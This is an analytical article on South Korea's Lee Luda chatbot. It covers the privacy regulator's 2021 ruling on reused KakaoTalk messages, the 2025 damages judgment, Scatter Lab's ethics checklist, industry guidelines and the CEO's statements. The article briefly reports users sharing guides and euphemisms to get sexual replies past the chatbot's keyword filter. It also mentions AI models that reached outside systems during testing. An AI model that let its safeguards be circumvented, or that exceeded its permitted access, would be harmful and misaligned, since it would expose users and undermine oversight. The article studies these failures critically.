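# Scatter Lab's AI ethics principles and Kim Jong-yoon's public statements on chatbot ethics

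## What the regulator found about Lee Luda

Scatter Lab is a South Korean company, with its office in Seoul, that develops conversational AI. It became widely known through Lee Luda, a chatbot whose persona (its fictional identity) was a 20-year-old woman student. The company released Luda in December 2020 and withdrew it within three weeks, after the chatbot had made hateful remarks about minorities and users had learned that the company built it from people's private messages. The Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), South Korea's privacy regulator, penalised the company in April 2021. Scatter Lab went on to write AI ethics principles and, with a government research institute, an ethics checklist for chatbots, while its chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, spoke publicly about what had gone wrong. A rebuilt chatbot, Luda 2.0, had its official launch in October 2022, so the original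 is now Luda 1.0. (English-language reports often spell the name "Iruda".)

Scatter Lab was founded in 2011. It had raised more than 6.4 billion won (about 5 million US dollars) from investors such as NCSOFT and SoftBank Ventures, according to Oh's *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics*. Before Luda, it made apps that analysed conversations. The most relevant was Science of Love, a dating-advice app with 7.5 million downloads by 2020, according to Verdict. Users uploaded their KakaoTalk chats with someone they were interested in, and the app analysed how engaged the other person was. Over 90% of South Koreans use KakaoTalk for messaging, so the uploads gave Scatter Lab an enormous stock of intimate, informal Korean, well suited to developing a chatbot that talks like a friend.

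### From release to suspension

Luda 1.0 launched on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020. On 30 December, a post about sexualising the chatbot appeared on Arca.live, a forum with mostly male users, and set off the first public dispute. Scatter Lab defended the service in a statement on 8 January 2021. By 11 January, users of Science of Love were planning to sue over their messages, and the Korea Artificial Intelligence Ethics Association was calling for a suspension. Lim reported in *'Iruda' Engulfed in Discrimination and Hate Controversy* that the company suspended the service and apologised that afternoon, but Hyo-jin Lee dates the suspension to 12 January in *Controversial chatbot leaves lessons on AI use ethics*. More than 750,000 people had used Luda by then, and over 80% of them were teenagers.

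Luda had three problems, which discussions of the case often treat as one. One was the chatbot's hostile remarks about minorities. When asked about lesbians, Luda answered, "I hate them, they are creepy." It described disabled people as "wrong" and gave a similarly hostile answer about Black people. Scatter Lab first explained that it had a filter for certain keywords and that the chatbot needed more training. Jeon Chang-bae, the ethics association's chairman, told Hyo-jin Lee that the developers should have run enough simulations and beta tests before the public release.

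On male-dominated forums, users also posted guides to making Luda respond to sexual commands, with screenshots as proof. The users bear some of the blame, but Lee Jae-woong, a former chief executive of Socar, argued that the developers had also made a bad choice. He said that women of Luda's age are easy targets for sexual harassment in South Korea, and that a company that considered this would have picked another age and gender. Oh goes further and treats the gendered design as a problem in itself.

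The last of the three was the use of private messages. According to Oh, Luda disclosed real names, bank accounts, and addresses down to the apartment building and unit number. Only this one fell to the PIPC, which enforces the Personal Information Protection Act. A chatbot can insult a minority without breaking that law, so the regulator's decision is good evidence about how Scatter Lab handled data but not about the hateful replies or the persona. The evidence for those is mostly screenshots and the company's own apology.

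### Replies that people had already written

The privacy case centers on how Luda 1.0 produced its answers. Jo, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*, gives the fullest account of what the PIPC found. Scatter Lab trained the underlying model on about 9.4 billion sentences from the KakaoTalk messages of some 600,000 users, or more than 15,000 sentences per user. It also put about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties into a response database. When someone wrote to Luda, the system selected one of those sentences and sent it.

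So in normal operation, Luda 1.0 repeated a real person's words instead of composing a reply. A generative model, the kind behind most current chatbots, builds an answer piece by piece from statistical patterns learned in training, and the result is usually new. It can sometimes reproduce a passage of its training text word for word, but that is a malfunction, and developers can test for it.

Suppose a woman once typed her address to her boyfriend. Training on that sentence only slightly adjusts a very large set of numbers. But if the company also puts the sentence in the response database, it is stored verbatim, and it may well be the best match when a stranger asks Luda where she lives. A better selection model makes this more likely, because the address is a good answer to the question. Protecting the woman's privacy then depends on cleaning the database beforehand. A filter that missed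 an identifying detail in one sentence out of every ten thousand would still leave ten thousand such sentences among 100 million.

Scatter Lab argued that there was no such danger. According to Asia Economy's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*, the company said that it had de-identified the database, that the database held only unconnected sentences, and that the model stored its data as vectors (lists of numbers), from which nothing personal could leak. The argument about vectors has some force for the model but does not apply to the database, which held text. Splitting up the conversations does help, because nobody can then read a whole exchange, but a single sentence can still hold a name and an address.

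The same design probably links the other two faults to this one. If Luda could only select stored sentences, then a real person had once typed its remark about lesbians. That person may have been writing about something else, and the remark may have applied to lesbians only because Luda used it to answer a user's question about them. Likewise, users who coaxed sexual talk out of Luda may have been getting lines that real women had written to their partners.

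### The decision of April 2021

The PIPC ruled on 28 April 2021, about 100 days after it began investigating. It found eight violations, issued corrective orders and imposed penalties of 103.3 million won (about 92,900 dollars), consisting of a 55.5 million won surcharge and a 47.8 million won administrative fine. The ruling was its first sanction against an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal data. The penalties were small, at about 172 won (some 15 US cents) for each of 600,000 users.

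Several of the violations concerned Science of Love and Text At, the apps that had collected the messages, and would have been violations even if Luda had never existed. Scatter Lab had processed information about people's sex lives without the separate consent the law requires. It had kept the data of users who had closed their accounts, and it had neither destroyed nor separately stored the data of users inactive for more than a year. It had also collected data on children under 14 without a guardian's consent, for both apps and for Luda. Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied* puts the number of children at over 200,000 and reports that none of the services checked users' ages at sign-up.

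The central question about Luda itself was whether users had consented to this use of their messages. Scatter Lab said they had, because the privacy policies of both apps listed "new service development" among the uses of the data, and the company treated logging in as consent to the policy. The PIPC rejected this argument. It reasoned that someone who reads those words cannot foresee that a chatbot will be built from their conversations, so the clause deprives them of control over their own information and exposes them to harm they cannot predict. *인공지능채팅 서비스의 개인정보보호법 위반으로 인한 제재처분 사례 분석* (Park 2021), a case note in a Korean law journal, describes a further step in the reasoning. Luda could reveal what users had written to other people, and the PIPC thought it hard to argue that anyone had agreed to that by logging in to a dating app. The PIPC therefore found that the company had used the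 messages beyond the purpose for which it collected them.

The remaining option was pseudonymisation, altering personal data so that it does not identify a person without additional information. Korean law allows companies some uses of pseudonymised data without fresh consent, and Park reads this exception as covering the development of new services. The exception was Scatter Lab's best justification for using the data without the missing consent, but it failed at each stage.

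The PIPC found that the company had taken no steps during training to delete or encrypt the names, phone numbers and addresses in the conversations. This contradicts Scatter Lab's claim in January that it had removed users' names, nicknames and email addresses, along with all digits and Latin letters. The company may have been referring to account details and the regulator to the text of the chats, but the PIPC had investigated, and its finding deserves more weight. Even the cleaning that Scatter Lab described would have been inadequate, because people in South Korea write each other's names in Korean script, which a filter for digits and Latin letters would miss.

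The live service's response database held chat sentences that the company had not pseudonymised, and Luda sent them to the public. Park lists this as a violation separate from the defective consent.

The last failure involved GitHub, a site where developers share code, where Scatter Lab had AI models and 1,431 KakaoTalk sentences posted from October 2019 to January 2021. The sentences contained 22 given names, 34 place names at the level of district or neighbourhood, and the sex of the speakers and their relationship to each other. The PIPC treated this material as pseudonymised data, but the law forbids including information that could identify a particular person when giving such data to third parties. An acquaintance might be able to identify someone from a first name combined with a neighbourhood and a romantic partner, though a first name alone would rarely be enough.

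Park, a partner in a Korean law firm, has some sympathy for companies in this position. Chat logs are unstructured text, and finding every identifying detail in them is extremely hard, so a business cannot easily tell how much cleaning will satisfy the regulator. Park would like the law to spare companies that miss something without intent or gross negligence, and the legislature to define fair uses of data. Any firm that trains models on conversations faces this difficulty, but it is not much of a defence for Scatter Lab, given the finding that the company had made no attempt to clean its training data.

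Yoon Jong-in, who chaired the PIPC, said that even the experts had disagreed about the case and that the debate had been more intense than ever before. Yoon thought the case was significant because it established that a company may not take information collected for one service and use it indiscriminately in another. The PIPC also planned a personal data checklist that AI developers could use to review their own systems. Civic groups had asked for firmer measures in a statement of 13 January, reported by Asia Economy, arguing that ethical conduct should not depend on companies' goodwill and that AI needed clear legal rules. Scatter Lab promised to carry out the corrective orders and to comply with the law and industry guidelines.

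### The person who uploaded nothing

Better wording in the privacy policy would not have solved the problem that only one of the two people in a chat had installed Science of Love. As Oh points out, Scatter Lab had at most the consent of the person who uploaded the conversation, and the other person had no way of knowing that the company held it. The PIPC's figure of 600,000 people covers only users of the apps. Nobody seems to have counted the people they were talking to, who may have been just as numerous.

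Consent does not work well for this second group, since a company cannot ask people it does not know, and the app's purpose was to examine someone's messages without telling them. An opt-out hardly works either, because people can object only if they know their data is being used. When Scatter Lab announced that it would discard Luda's database and model, it also said that it would exclude objecting users' data from future models.

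Protection would instead have to depend mostly on pseudonymisation, which is particularly difficult with chat text. In private conversations, people often write the other person's name but seldom their own. Removing the account holder's details therefore still leaves the other person exposed, even though that person, unlike the account holder, had not agreed to anything.

### The users' suit

Some of the app's users sued jointly, and 286 people had applied to join the action by the evening of 21 January 2021, according to Kang's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins*. On 12 June 2025, the Seoul Eastern District Court found that Scatter Lab had not obtained clear and meaningful consent and ordered the company to pay each affected user between 100,000 and 400,000 won (roughly 73 to 290 dollars) in damages.

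According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, the company argued that it had pseudonymised the data sufficiently and that training the chatbot counted as "scientific research", for which the law requires no consent. The court accepted neither defence, and on pseudonymisation it reached the same result as the PIPC had in 2021.

The regulator's penalty amounts to 172 won per user, and even the lowest award is nearly 600 times that. The total cost to Scatter Lab depends almost entirely on how many people sued. If all 286 early applicants received the top award, the total would be about 114 million won, close to the PIPC's penalty, though the number of plaintiffs may have changed by the time of the judgment. If all 600,000 users received the lowest award, the total would be 60 billion won, more than nine times the investment the company had raised before Luda.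 Wooyoung Lee reported in July 2025 that Scatter Lab had appealed (*South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*), and Hogan Lovells lists the judgment as in effect while the appeal is pending.

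## What Scatter Lab and the government wrote down

The Ministry of Science and ICT, which is responsible for AI policy, and the Korea Information Society Development Institute (KISDI), a government research institute, issued South Korea's national AI ethics standards in December 2020, the month Scatter Lab released Luda. The standards consist of three principles, which Oh translates as human dignity, the public good of society and the fitness of technology for its purpose, and ten requirements for putting them into practice. They are not legally binding, so no authority could penalise a company for failing to follow them. When the Korea Artificial Intelligence Ethics Association called for Luda's suspension in January 2021, it complained that Scatter Lab had launched the chatbot without following ethics guidelines, as Lim reported.

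The ten requirements apply to every kind of AI, so a developer has to work out what each one means for its own product. The table lists them in plain words, each with an example of a question it might raise for a chatbot. These questions do not come from Scatter Lab's checklist.

| Requirement | In plain words | A possible question for a chatbot's developer |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | AI should respect everyone's rights and freedoms. | Could a reply degrade or threaten the user? |
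| Privacy | Developers should protect private life at every stage. | Does any stored sentence identify a person? |
| Diversity | AI should treat different people fairly. | How does the chatbot reply when a user mentions lesbians or disabled people? |
| Prevention of harm | Nobody should use AI to hurt people. | What does the chatbot reply to a user who mentions suicide? |
| Public good | AI should benefit society as well as its customers. | Do users see more or less of other people? |
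| Solidarity | All groups, and future generations, should have a fair share in AI. | Did minorities have a say in the design? |
| Data management | Companies should use data only for its stated purpose and check it for bias. | Did the people who wrote the messages know about the chatbot? |
| Accountability | It should be clear who answers for harm. | Who can suspend the service, and on what grounds? |
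| Safety | Developers should prevent foreseeable dangers. | Have testers tried to provoke hateful replies? |
| Transparency | People should know when they are dealing with AI. | Does the user know that Luda is a program? |

The data management requirement already ruled out using a dating app's messages to build a chatbot, the practice for which the PIPC penalised Scatter Lab four months later.

### From principles to a checklist

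Scatter Lab published its own ethics principles in early 2022, about a year after it suspended Luda. That August, the company replaced them with the Scatter Lab AI Chatbot Ethics Checklist, which builds on them. The checklist is a set of questions that a developer uses to review its own system, with no outside examiner.

In the parts of the checklist that Oh translated, Scatter Lab states its general commitments. The company believes that people need close relationships, which give them courage and help them understand themselves, and that all of its AI should serve this end. It also promises to follow society's shared ethics and to keep improving its technology and ethical practice. These are statements of purpose that almost any chatbot could satisfy. The detail had to come from the ten national requirements, which the checklist follows. Alongside them, the company discusses where it failed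 with Luda 1.0 and what it intends to do in Luda 2.0.

Scatter Lab presented this work at the AI Ethics Policy Forum, which the ministry had launched in February 2022 with thirty members from industry, AI, ethics, education, law and the public sector. At the second meeting, on 8 June, the company reported on its progress and shared the main improvements in Luda 2.0 and a draft of the checklist, Cha reported in *Ministry of Science and ICT Holds 2nd Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Forum*. Kim Jong-yoon presented the final draft at the third meeting on 26 August, as Cha reported in *The Homework Left by 'Iruda'*.

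Luda 2.0 was in pilot operation in June and in open beta testing by August, so the company was writing the questions while it tested the product. The developers therefore had the advantage of knowing from experience what could go wrong, but they could also have left out any question to which Luda 2.0 had no good answer.

Outsiders may have limited that risk. Oh reports that Scatter Lab wrote the checklist with KISDI, academics, legal professionals and civic organisations, but does not say who contributed what. KISDI's influence is the easiest to see, since the checklist follows the national standards. Although outsiders helped choose the questions, Scatter Lab was responsible for checking the answers.

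### Following the privacy requirement through

A company that builds a chatbot from people's messages could reasonably turn the privacy requirement into the question, "Have we removed everything that could identify a person from the training data and the stored replies?" According to Oh, Scatter Lab's answer in the checklist consists mainly of technical improvements to how the company handles data and trains its models.

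A developer can sincerely answer yes on a self-checklist and still be wrong. Scatter Lab had claimed that its messages were clean before the PIPC found otherwise. If the company had filled in such a checklist before releasing Luda 1.0, it would quite likely have ticked the privacy box.

To verify the answer, an outside examiner would first need a random sample of the stored text. If they read 30,000 sentences and found no identifying detail, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than one sentence in 10,000 contained one. Even then, a database as large as Luda 1.0's could contain thousands of such sentences. The examiner would also need dated copies of the consent screens, and records linking each batch of messages to people who had agreed to this use. To check a generative model, they would have to try to make it reproduce its training text.

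A company cannot simply publish this evidence, because releasing a sample of private messages would be another breach of privacy. Somebody has to examine it in confidence, with the power to demand more evidence, and a self-checklist does not provide for such an examiner.

The PIPC does have that power, and it published a checklist on 31 May 2021, about a month after it penalised Scatter Lab. The PIPC's *인공지능(AI) 개인정보보호 자율점검표* (2021), or "AI Personal Information Protection Self-Checklist", is for developers and operators of AI services. Companies fill it in themselves, so it is easy to confuse with Scatter Lab's, but it covers only personal data, and it combines recommendations with duties under the Personal Information Protection Act. Unlike the promises in Scatter Lab's checklist, those duties are legally binding, and the PIPC can investigate a developer who neglects them, even if the developer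 ticked the relevant box.

A self-checklist therefore matters least for the privacy part of the Luda affair, because a regulator enforces the rule. The hateful replies and the persona lay outside the PIPC's remit, so the company's own ethics principles were almost the only safeguard there.

### What Oh found in the checklist

Oh, a researcher at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and a native Korean speaker, translated the checklist and read it line by line, examining its word choices and unstated assumptions as well as its explicit content. This method, called close reading, comes from the humanities and suits a document like this one, whose omissions can matter as much as its commitments.

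Scatter Lab's checklist begins with messages from users who missed Luda, including one who wrote that the chatbot gave them courage. The company offers their grief as proof of Luda's value, and adds that Luda's Facebook page drew 30,000 likes and 10,000 comments on the chatbot's birthday in June 2021, five months after the service had ended. The rest of the checklist treats Luda as technology with faults to repair. Oh considers this a contradiction, but it need not be one, since people's attachment to a product is a good reason to repair it. The messages do raise the question of what a company owes to people who grieve when it switches off a chatbot, which better data handling cannot answer.

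Oh mainly criticises the company for treating ethical faults as technical ones. The company proposes better data handling and training but does not reconsider the persona or how users behave towards the chatbot. The criticism is weaker for data handling, since removing addresses from a database is a technical task, and the PIPC penalised Scatter Lab partly for not doing it. It is stronger for the persona, because no filter can correct the choice to give a chatbot the identity of a 20-year-old woman.

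According to Oh, Scatter Lab says in the checklist that it filtered out conversations that did not fit the persona of a female college student, such as talk of compulsory military service or professional work. The messages had come from users of any gender and age. Because the company filtered its data to fit the persona, it is hard to defend a review that covers the data but leaves out the persona.

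The weakest part of the document is its treatment of sexual harassment, on which Oh found only one sentence. Scatter Lab writes that it "has seriously considered the issues" of sexual harassment, sexual exploitation and the representation of femininity, and that it keeps thinking about how to grow and be a positive influence. Oh calls this vague and perfunctory, and elsewhere refers to the company's "silence" on harassment. "Silence" is slightly too strong, but the sentence contains nothing anyone could check. A usable commitment might have specified how Luda 2.0 should reply to a sexual command and how often it had replied that way in tests.

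Oh acknowledges that the study concentrates on the original controversy and does not fully address later versions of the chatbot. The study also covers a single case, closely tied to South Korean society, and Oh does not generalise from it. A close reading can establish what Scatter Lab committed to in writing, but the company may have done more or less than that. A reporter for The Asia Business Daily judged in *High User Immersion on Scatter Lab's AI Platform 'Zeta'* that the ethical guidelines still seemed insufficient in Zeta, the company's later role-play app.

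### The ministry's case for self-regulation

In May 2021, well before Kim's presentation, the government responded to the Luda affair with a strategy that relied on helping developers. Cha's *The Task Left by the 'Iruda Incident'* lists a guidebook to the legal, ethical and technical requirements, a one-stop support scheme and publicly produced training data. Cha's *Controversy Over Hate and Racist Remarks* describes the policy as private self-regulation with state support and compares it with those of the European Union and the United States.

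Eom Yeol, the ministry's AI policy officer, defended this policy at the August 2022 forum, arguing that companies' own efforts are crucial to developing AI that the public can trust without hindering innovation. Eom said the ministry would support self-regulation that took account of the state of the technology, developments abroad and the views of those affected.

Self-regulation has several advantages. Developers know their systems better than officials do, and a company can revise a checklist in weeks, whereas a law may take years. It can also reach conduct that no law covers, such as a chatbot's insults, but Oh found Scatter Lab's checklist thin on this kind of conduct. The company set out technical remedies for privacy, where a regulator had already penalised it, but wrote only one sentence on harassment, where it faced no penalty. One document cannot prove that the threat of a penalty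 made the difference, although a sceptic of self-regulation would have predicted this pattern. A ministry that relies on voluntary effort also has little power to demand more from the company.

### From one company to an industry

The ministry meant Scatter Lab's checklist to be useful to other companies. At the August forum, Wrtn Technologies, which makes AI writing tools, presented a draft checklist for its own product, and Alchera, which develops video recognition, reported on reliability tests of its wildfire detector. According to Cha, the ministry planned to turn what it learned at the forum into public checklists for chatbots, crisis detection and writing. The Korea Times' *Korea issues first AI ethics checklist* reports that a separate body, the Korea Agency for Technology and Standards, issued a more general checklist for developers, providers and users.

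The Korea Internet Self-governance Organization (KISO), an industry body whose members include the internet companies Naver and Kakao, began work on chatbot guidelines in October 2022, the month Luda 2.0 officially launched. Scatter Lab and SimSimi, which has run a chatbot since 2002, took part in the committee responsible for them. KISO adopted the guidelines on 21 August 2023 and described them as the first chatbot ethics guidelines from a private Korean body (KISO, 2023). Members apply them voluntarily.

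KISO sets out five principles: respect for human dignity and rights, privacy and information security, respect for diversity, transparency, and responsibility. It then gives separate duties to developers, operators and users. Some of these are fairly concrete:

- Developers should tell users before a conversation starts that they are talking to a chatbot. KISO allows exceptions where concealment works better, such as counselling or calming people with dementia.
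- Developers should inform users that what they type may serve to train the chatbot.
- Operators may warn or temporarily block users who abuse the chatbot, and should try to publish a policy that explains how users can object. They may withhold all or part of that policy to protect trade secrets.
- Users should speak appropriately to the chatbot and report serious faults.

The provisions on abusive users respond to the harassment of Luda, and they are more specific than Scatter Lab's sentence on harassment. KISO even asks developers to try to ensure that users respect the chatbot as a partner in conversation. But its guidelines have no provision on choosing a persona, so they don't address the designers' part in the harassment.

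The privacy provisions have a similar gap. The privacy principle protects users' personal information, and the notice about training covers what they type into the chatbot. The messages used for Luda 1.0 came from another app, and half of the people in those conversations had used neither product. KISO requires compliance with the law, so the guidelines would not have permitted what Scatter Lab did. But a developer could work through all the privacy duties without having to ask where its training data came from.

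KISO prefers voluntary rules for a reason similar to the ministry's. KISO argues that chatbots are at an early stage and that public measures aimed only at their dangers could keep people from benefiting from them. Lee Jae-shin, the professor who chaired the committee, said self-regulation is flexible, fast and efficient.

### The national principles of August 2026

The government replaced the 2020 standards on 21 August 2026. The new text, *Korea Artificial Intelligence Ethics Principles* (2026), has three values (human dignity, the common good and the sustainability of humanity) and seven principles:

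- **Human-centredness:** AI should support people's judgement, and people should be able to intervene and should not rely on it too heavily.
- **Privacy:** companies should process personal data only for a set purpose and should respect people's control over it.
- **Fairness and inclusiveness:** developers should prevent unjust discrimination, and everyone should have access to AI.
- **Accountability:** those involved should know their responsibilities and provide real redress for harm.
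- **Safety:** AI should not damage people's lives, their physical or mental health, or their property.
- **Reliability:** AI should perform consistently and stay within its permitted role.
- **Transparency:** people should be able to find out where AI is in use and what its limits are.

According to a post on the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR, the government kept the spirit of the 2020 standards but rewrote them entirely. An AI law had since come into force, and its Article 27 provides for such principles. The post also notes that the government mentions AI models that reached outside systems during testing, which is a very different danger from an offensive chatbot.

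Even so, parts of the new text fit the Luda case better than the old text did. Its category of "affected" people, who need not be users, would include the other person in an uploaded chat. In its guidance, the government also asks users not to enter other people's private conversations into AI in ways that violate their privacy. Science of Love depended on users doing more or less that. This request is part of a wider change, singled out in Money Today's *Government finalizes AI ethics principles* (2026), to make users responsible as well as developers.

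None of it is binding. The government says its detailed guidance adds no new duties, and it declines to rank the principles in case they conflict. Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs a centre for AI, data and policy at Gachon University, told Gyu-lee Lee (2026), in *Korea sets national principles for AI ethics*, that "there are no sanctions for not following them". Choi did not think the principles should be more prescriptive, because ethical problems differ so much between services, and wanted the private sector to work harder on concrete codes for particular services. Scatter Lab's 2022 checklist was a code of that kind, but it was still vague about harassment, which it covered in only one sentence.

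A week earlier, critics had raised a different problem at a public debate on the draft, as Kim Mi-jung (2026) reported in *정부, 'AI 윤리원칙' 초안 공개*. Lee Ji-eun of the civic group People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy asked for procedures by which people could object and obtain redress, and wanted companies to set up systems for independent, objective audits of their AI's social effects. Industry representatives asked for more guidance. Kim Hyun-joo of the Korea AI and Software Industry Association pointed out that small companies, unlike large ones, can rarely afford staff who work only on AI ethics, and called for a detailed commentary and an online advice service.

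Kim Kyung-hoon, who leads AI safety at Kakao, welcomed the draft but urged caution about making training data disclosure part of transparency, since this touches on copyright and trade secrets. The transparency principle the government adopted a week later does not mention training data. Lee Jin-su, an AI policy official at the ministry, described law as a hard norm and ethics principles as a soft one, and said the ministry would keep revising the principles. It planned to publish a commentary with worked cases in the second half of 2026 and to prepare another self-checklist for industry.

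## What Kim Jong-yoon said about the lessons

In August 2021, seven months after Scatter Lab suspended Luda 1.0, Kim Jong-yoon and the product manager Choi Ye-ji told the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo about their plans for a comeback. *Lee Lu-da 2.0* (Chea, 2021) printed most of the answers without identifying the speaker, so some may be Choi's.

When asked why the company was carrying on after so many scandals, Kim said it had to. He argued that people find it hard to accept one another regardless of looks or social position, so good relationships are rare, and those who lack them miss out on happiness, self-esteem and the will to take on challenges. He called this the "inequality of relationships". A state can reduce income gaps through policy, but Kim believed it cannot give people someone who loves and encourages them as they are. He thought an AI friend could, and cited letters from users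 as evidence, including one from a user whom Luda had wished a happy birthday when the user's own parents had not.

The letters are good evidence that some people valued Luda, but weak evidence about the typical user, because people who felt nothing for the chatbot had no reason to write. Kim's argument also depends on how Luda affects users' other relationships. The inequality shrinks if a lonely teenager gains confidence from Luda and starts talking to classmates, but it may grow if the teenager gives up on classmates. To find out, a researcher would have to follow users for some months and compare their loneliness and social contacts with those of similar people who had no chatbot. The figures Scatter Lab later reported measured how much people used Luda.

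### Consent, names and new sentences

Kim said the company had rewritten the terms of Science of Love and was again asking users for permission to collect and use their conversations. If the new terms mentioned a chatbot, they met the PIPC's objection that nobody could have foreseen a chatbot from the words "new service development". The company still didn't have consent from the other person in each chat, who was not asked to accept any terms.

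Kim said that Scatter Lab now protected that person by removing identifying details more strictly than the government suggested, and that outside experts regularly evaluated this work. He did not name the experts or give their results. In the same interview, he said the company had removed such details "very strictly" from the data for Luda 1.0. But more than three months earlier, the PIPC had found that the company had not cleaned the conversations used for training.

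In material released with its apology of 13 January 2021, Scatter Lab had already admitted that its automatic filter missed some real names in the samples it posted on GitHub, as Cho reported in *Apology from 'Iruda' Developer After 5 Days of Controversy*. Kim's promise of stricter cleaning would have been more convincing if it had come with an error rate measured by one of the outside experts.

His other change was to have the new Luda say only sentences that were not in the database. It would take the structure of a stored sentence and change the content. In Kim's example, "I'm still doing this" might become "I'm working hard".

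This removed the worst feature of Luda 1.0, which could send a stranger the exact words that a woman had typed to her boyfriend. But a newly generated sentence can still reveal personal information. If the database contains "I live in block 3, flat 502", the model could produce "My place is flat 502 in block 3", which nobody wrote but which still gives away the address. Generating new sentences therefore protects privacy only if the data is also carefully cleaned. Kim seems to have seen the change partly as a way to regain trust. He agreed with the interviewers that people may feel that data is theirs even when a company can lawfully use it, and said that no filter would be enough if users could not accept the result.

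### The 20 screenshots

The interviewers also asked whether Luda 1.0 had repeated its database word for word. Kim did not answer directly. He said that about 20 screenshots had caused controversy and that 19 of them were either manipulated or "mosaics", presumably images that someone had partly pixelated. He said the company had been unable to explain this at the time because one misunderstanding had followed another.

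Kim did not say how many of the 19 screenshots were fakes and how many were only pixelated. The difference matters because a pixelated screenshot may be genuine. Anyone who posts a picture of a leaked address has a good reason to hide the address. If Scatter Lab had kept its conversation logs, it could have checked each image against them and let an outsider confirm the result.

Even if all 19 were fakes, the PIPC's main findings would stand, because they concerned what was in the response database and how the company had obtained the messages. The claim also doesn't account for the hateful replies. Kim was answering a question about repeated sentences and leaked details, and when the interviewers asked about offensive remarks, he accepted that the company's precautions had been insufficient.

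### Why 2,000 testers were too few

Before the launch, Scatter Lab ran a pilot with some 2,000 people for about six months. The company picked out biased and violent keywords from their conversations and blocked Luda from using them. After the launch, by Kim's count, 820,000 people talked to the chatbot (other reports put the number at 750,000), and they found many provocations that the pilot had missed.

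The arithmetic supports him. If a fraction *p* of users independently try a particular provocation, the chance that at least one of *n* testers tries it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If one user in 10,000 tries it, the chance that it comes up in a pilot with 2,000 testers is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 18%. The full service would receive it about 82 times. The one-in-10,000 rate is illustrative, since nobody has published the real rates.

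| Share of users who try a provocation | Chance that the pilot meets it | Expected number of users who try it in the full service |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 86% | 820 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 18% | 82 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2% | 8 |

If there were 100 provocations, each tried by one user in 10,000, the pilot would probably miss about 82 of them, and the public would find nearly all of them. The company would have needed about 30,000 testers for a 95% chance of seeing any given one.

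The real gap could have been smaller or larger than this. Counting people exaggerates the difference in total use, because pilot users had six months to come across a problem and the public had less than three weeks. But members of the public did not act independently. Once someone posted a guide to making Luda talk about sex, thousands of others could follow it.

The calculation is also a weak excuse for the replies that caused the most anger. A few testers with a list of minorities could have asked the chatbot about lesbians, disabled people and Black people in an afternoon, without 30,000 volunteers. Random users can find problems that developers cannot imagine, but for predictable dangers it is much cheaper to pay people to provoke the system on purpose.

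Lee Jae-woong, the former Socar chief executive, made a similar point while Luda was still running. According to Choi Eun-young's *'Female College Student AI' Iruda Faces Homophobia Controversy*, he wrote that the developers should have filtered out discrimination from the start, even if they had not anticipated misuse. Buaeri's *AI 'Iruda' Faces Hate Speech Controversy* reports that he wanted the company to suspend the service until it passed at least a minimum test for discrimination and hate.

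Kim had written on the company's blog on 8 January 2021 that keywords could not block every inappropriate conversation. Users were already getting round the banned sexual terms with euphemisms. A keyword filter would also miss some of Luda's own replies, such as "I hate them, they are creepy", which contains no slur. For the new version, Kim promised ethics consultations with experts and beta tests with ordinary people.

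### Three people judging each item

Scatter Lab also planned to label its data more thoroughly. Kim said the company was writing a guideline based on government standards, research on AI ethics and general social norms, and that three people would then judge whether each item was discriminatory. He conceded that such judgements are subjective and that even scholars have no clear answer.

Three reviewers are better than one if their mistakes are independent. If each misjudges one item in ten and the majority decides, the group is wrong only when at least two of them err on the same item, which happens 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). Kim did not say how the company would settle disagreements. If one objection were enough to reject an item, only one discriminatory item in 1,000 would get through, but the reviewers would also reject 27% of the harmless ones.

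None of this helps with a prejudice that all three share. If one item in 20 contains a remark about disabled people that all three reviewers consider normal, they will all approve it, and so would a fourth with the same outlook. The company would need reviewers who differ in the relevant ways, including members of the groups that Luda had insulted. Kim did not describe how he chose the reviewers.

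Kim also recognised that a sentence can change its meaning with the context. He gave the example "I don't like that person", which is harmless in most conversations and discriminatory in some. Read on its own, Luda's remark about lesbians could be about something else, such as spiders, and three conscientious reviewers might well approve it. They would see the problem only if they read the reply together with the question. With a generative model, they would also have to check its output, since clean training data does not guarantee clean replies.

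### Who designed the persona, and who taught it

Many people objected to the persona. Kim said they believed that misogynistic male developers in their thirties had invented an obedient, cute 20-year-old woman. He replied that Luda was the work of women in their twenties and thirties who cared about women's rights, including Choi Ye-ji, and he denied that they had created it for sexual harassment.

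In a broadcast interview that Oh quotes, Choi said the team had considered both male and female characters. Most of its members were women, so they thought they would be better at creating a female one. Their main audience was teenage girls and women in their twenties and thirties.

Oh finds this insufficient because it presents the persona as a marketing choice, in a culture that treats friendliness and intimacy as a woman's job. Oh adds that Kim, his co-founders and most of the company's engineers are men. This does not necessarily contradict Choi, because a mostly male company can have a mostly female team, and neither Oh nor Choi gives numbers.

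The messages came from a dating app, and Oh's better objection is that Luda therefore learned to talk as young women do with men who interest them romantically. This could make a chatbot compliant even if every developer was a committed feminist. As Oh acknowledges, the explanation remains a hypothesis because Scatter Lab has not disclosed what the conversations contained.

Kim's reply is a reasonable answer to an accusation about motives, but it doesn't answer the objection that a young female persona was an obvious target for harassment, whoever designed it. That objection is harder to dismiss because Kim said on 8 January that, from the company's experience, it was "fully expected" that people would treat AI in socially unacceptable ways. Since the company expected abuse, it had more reason to consider which persona would attract it.

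Oh also criticises how Kim described Luda's faults. In the statement announcing the suspension, Kim compared the chatbot to an "immature child" that had just begun talking to people. In another interview, he said Luda was too young to have learned what is disrespectful, using a Korean word (버릇없다) that older people apply almost exclusively to the young. Oh argues that this comparison shifts responsibility from the developers to everyone who talked to the chatbot.

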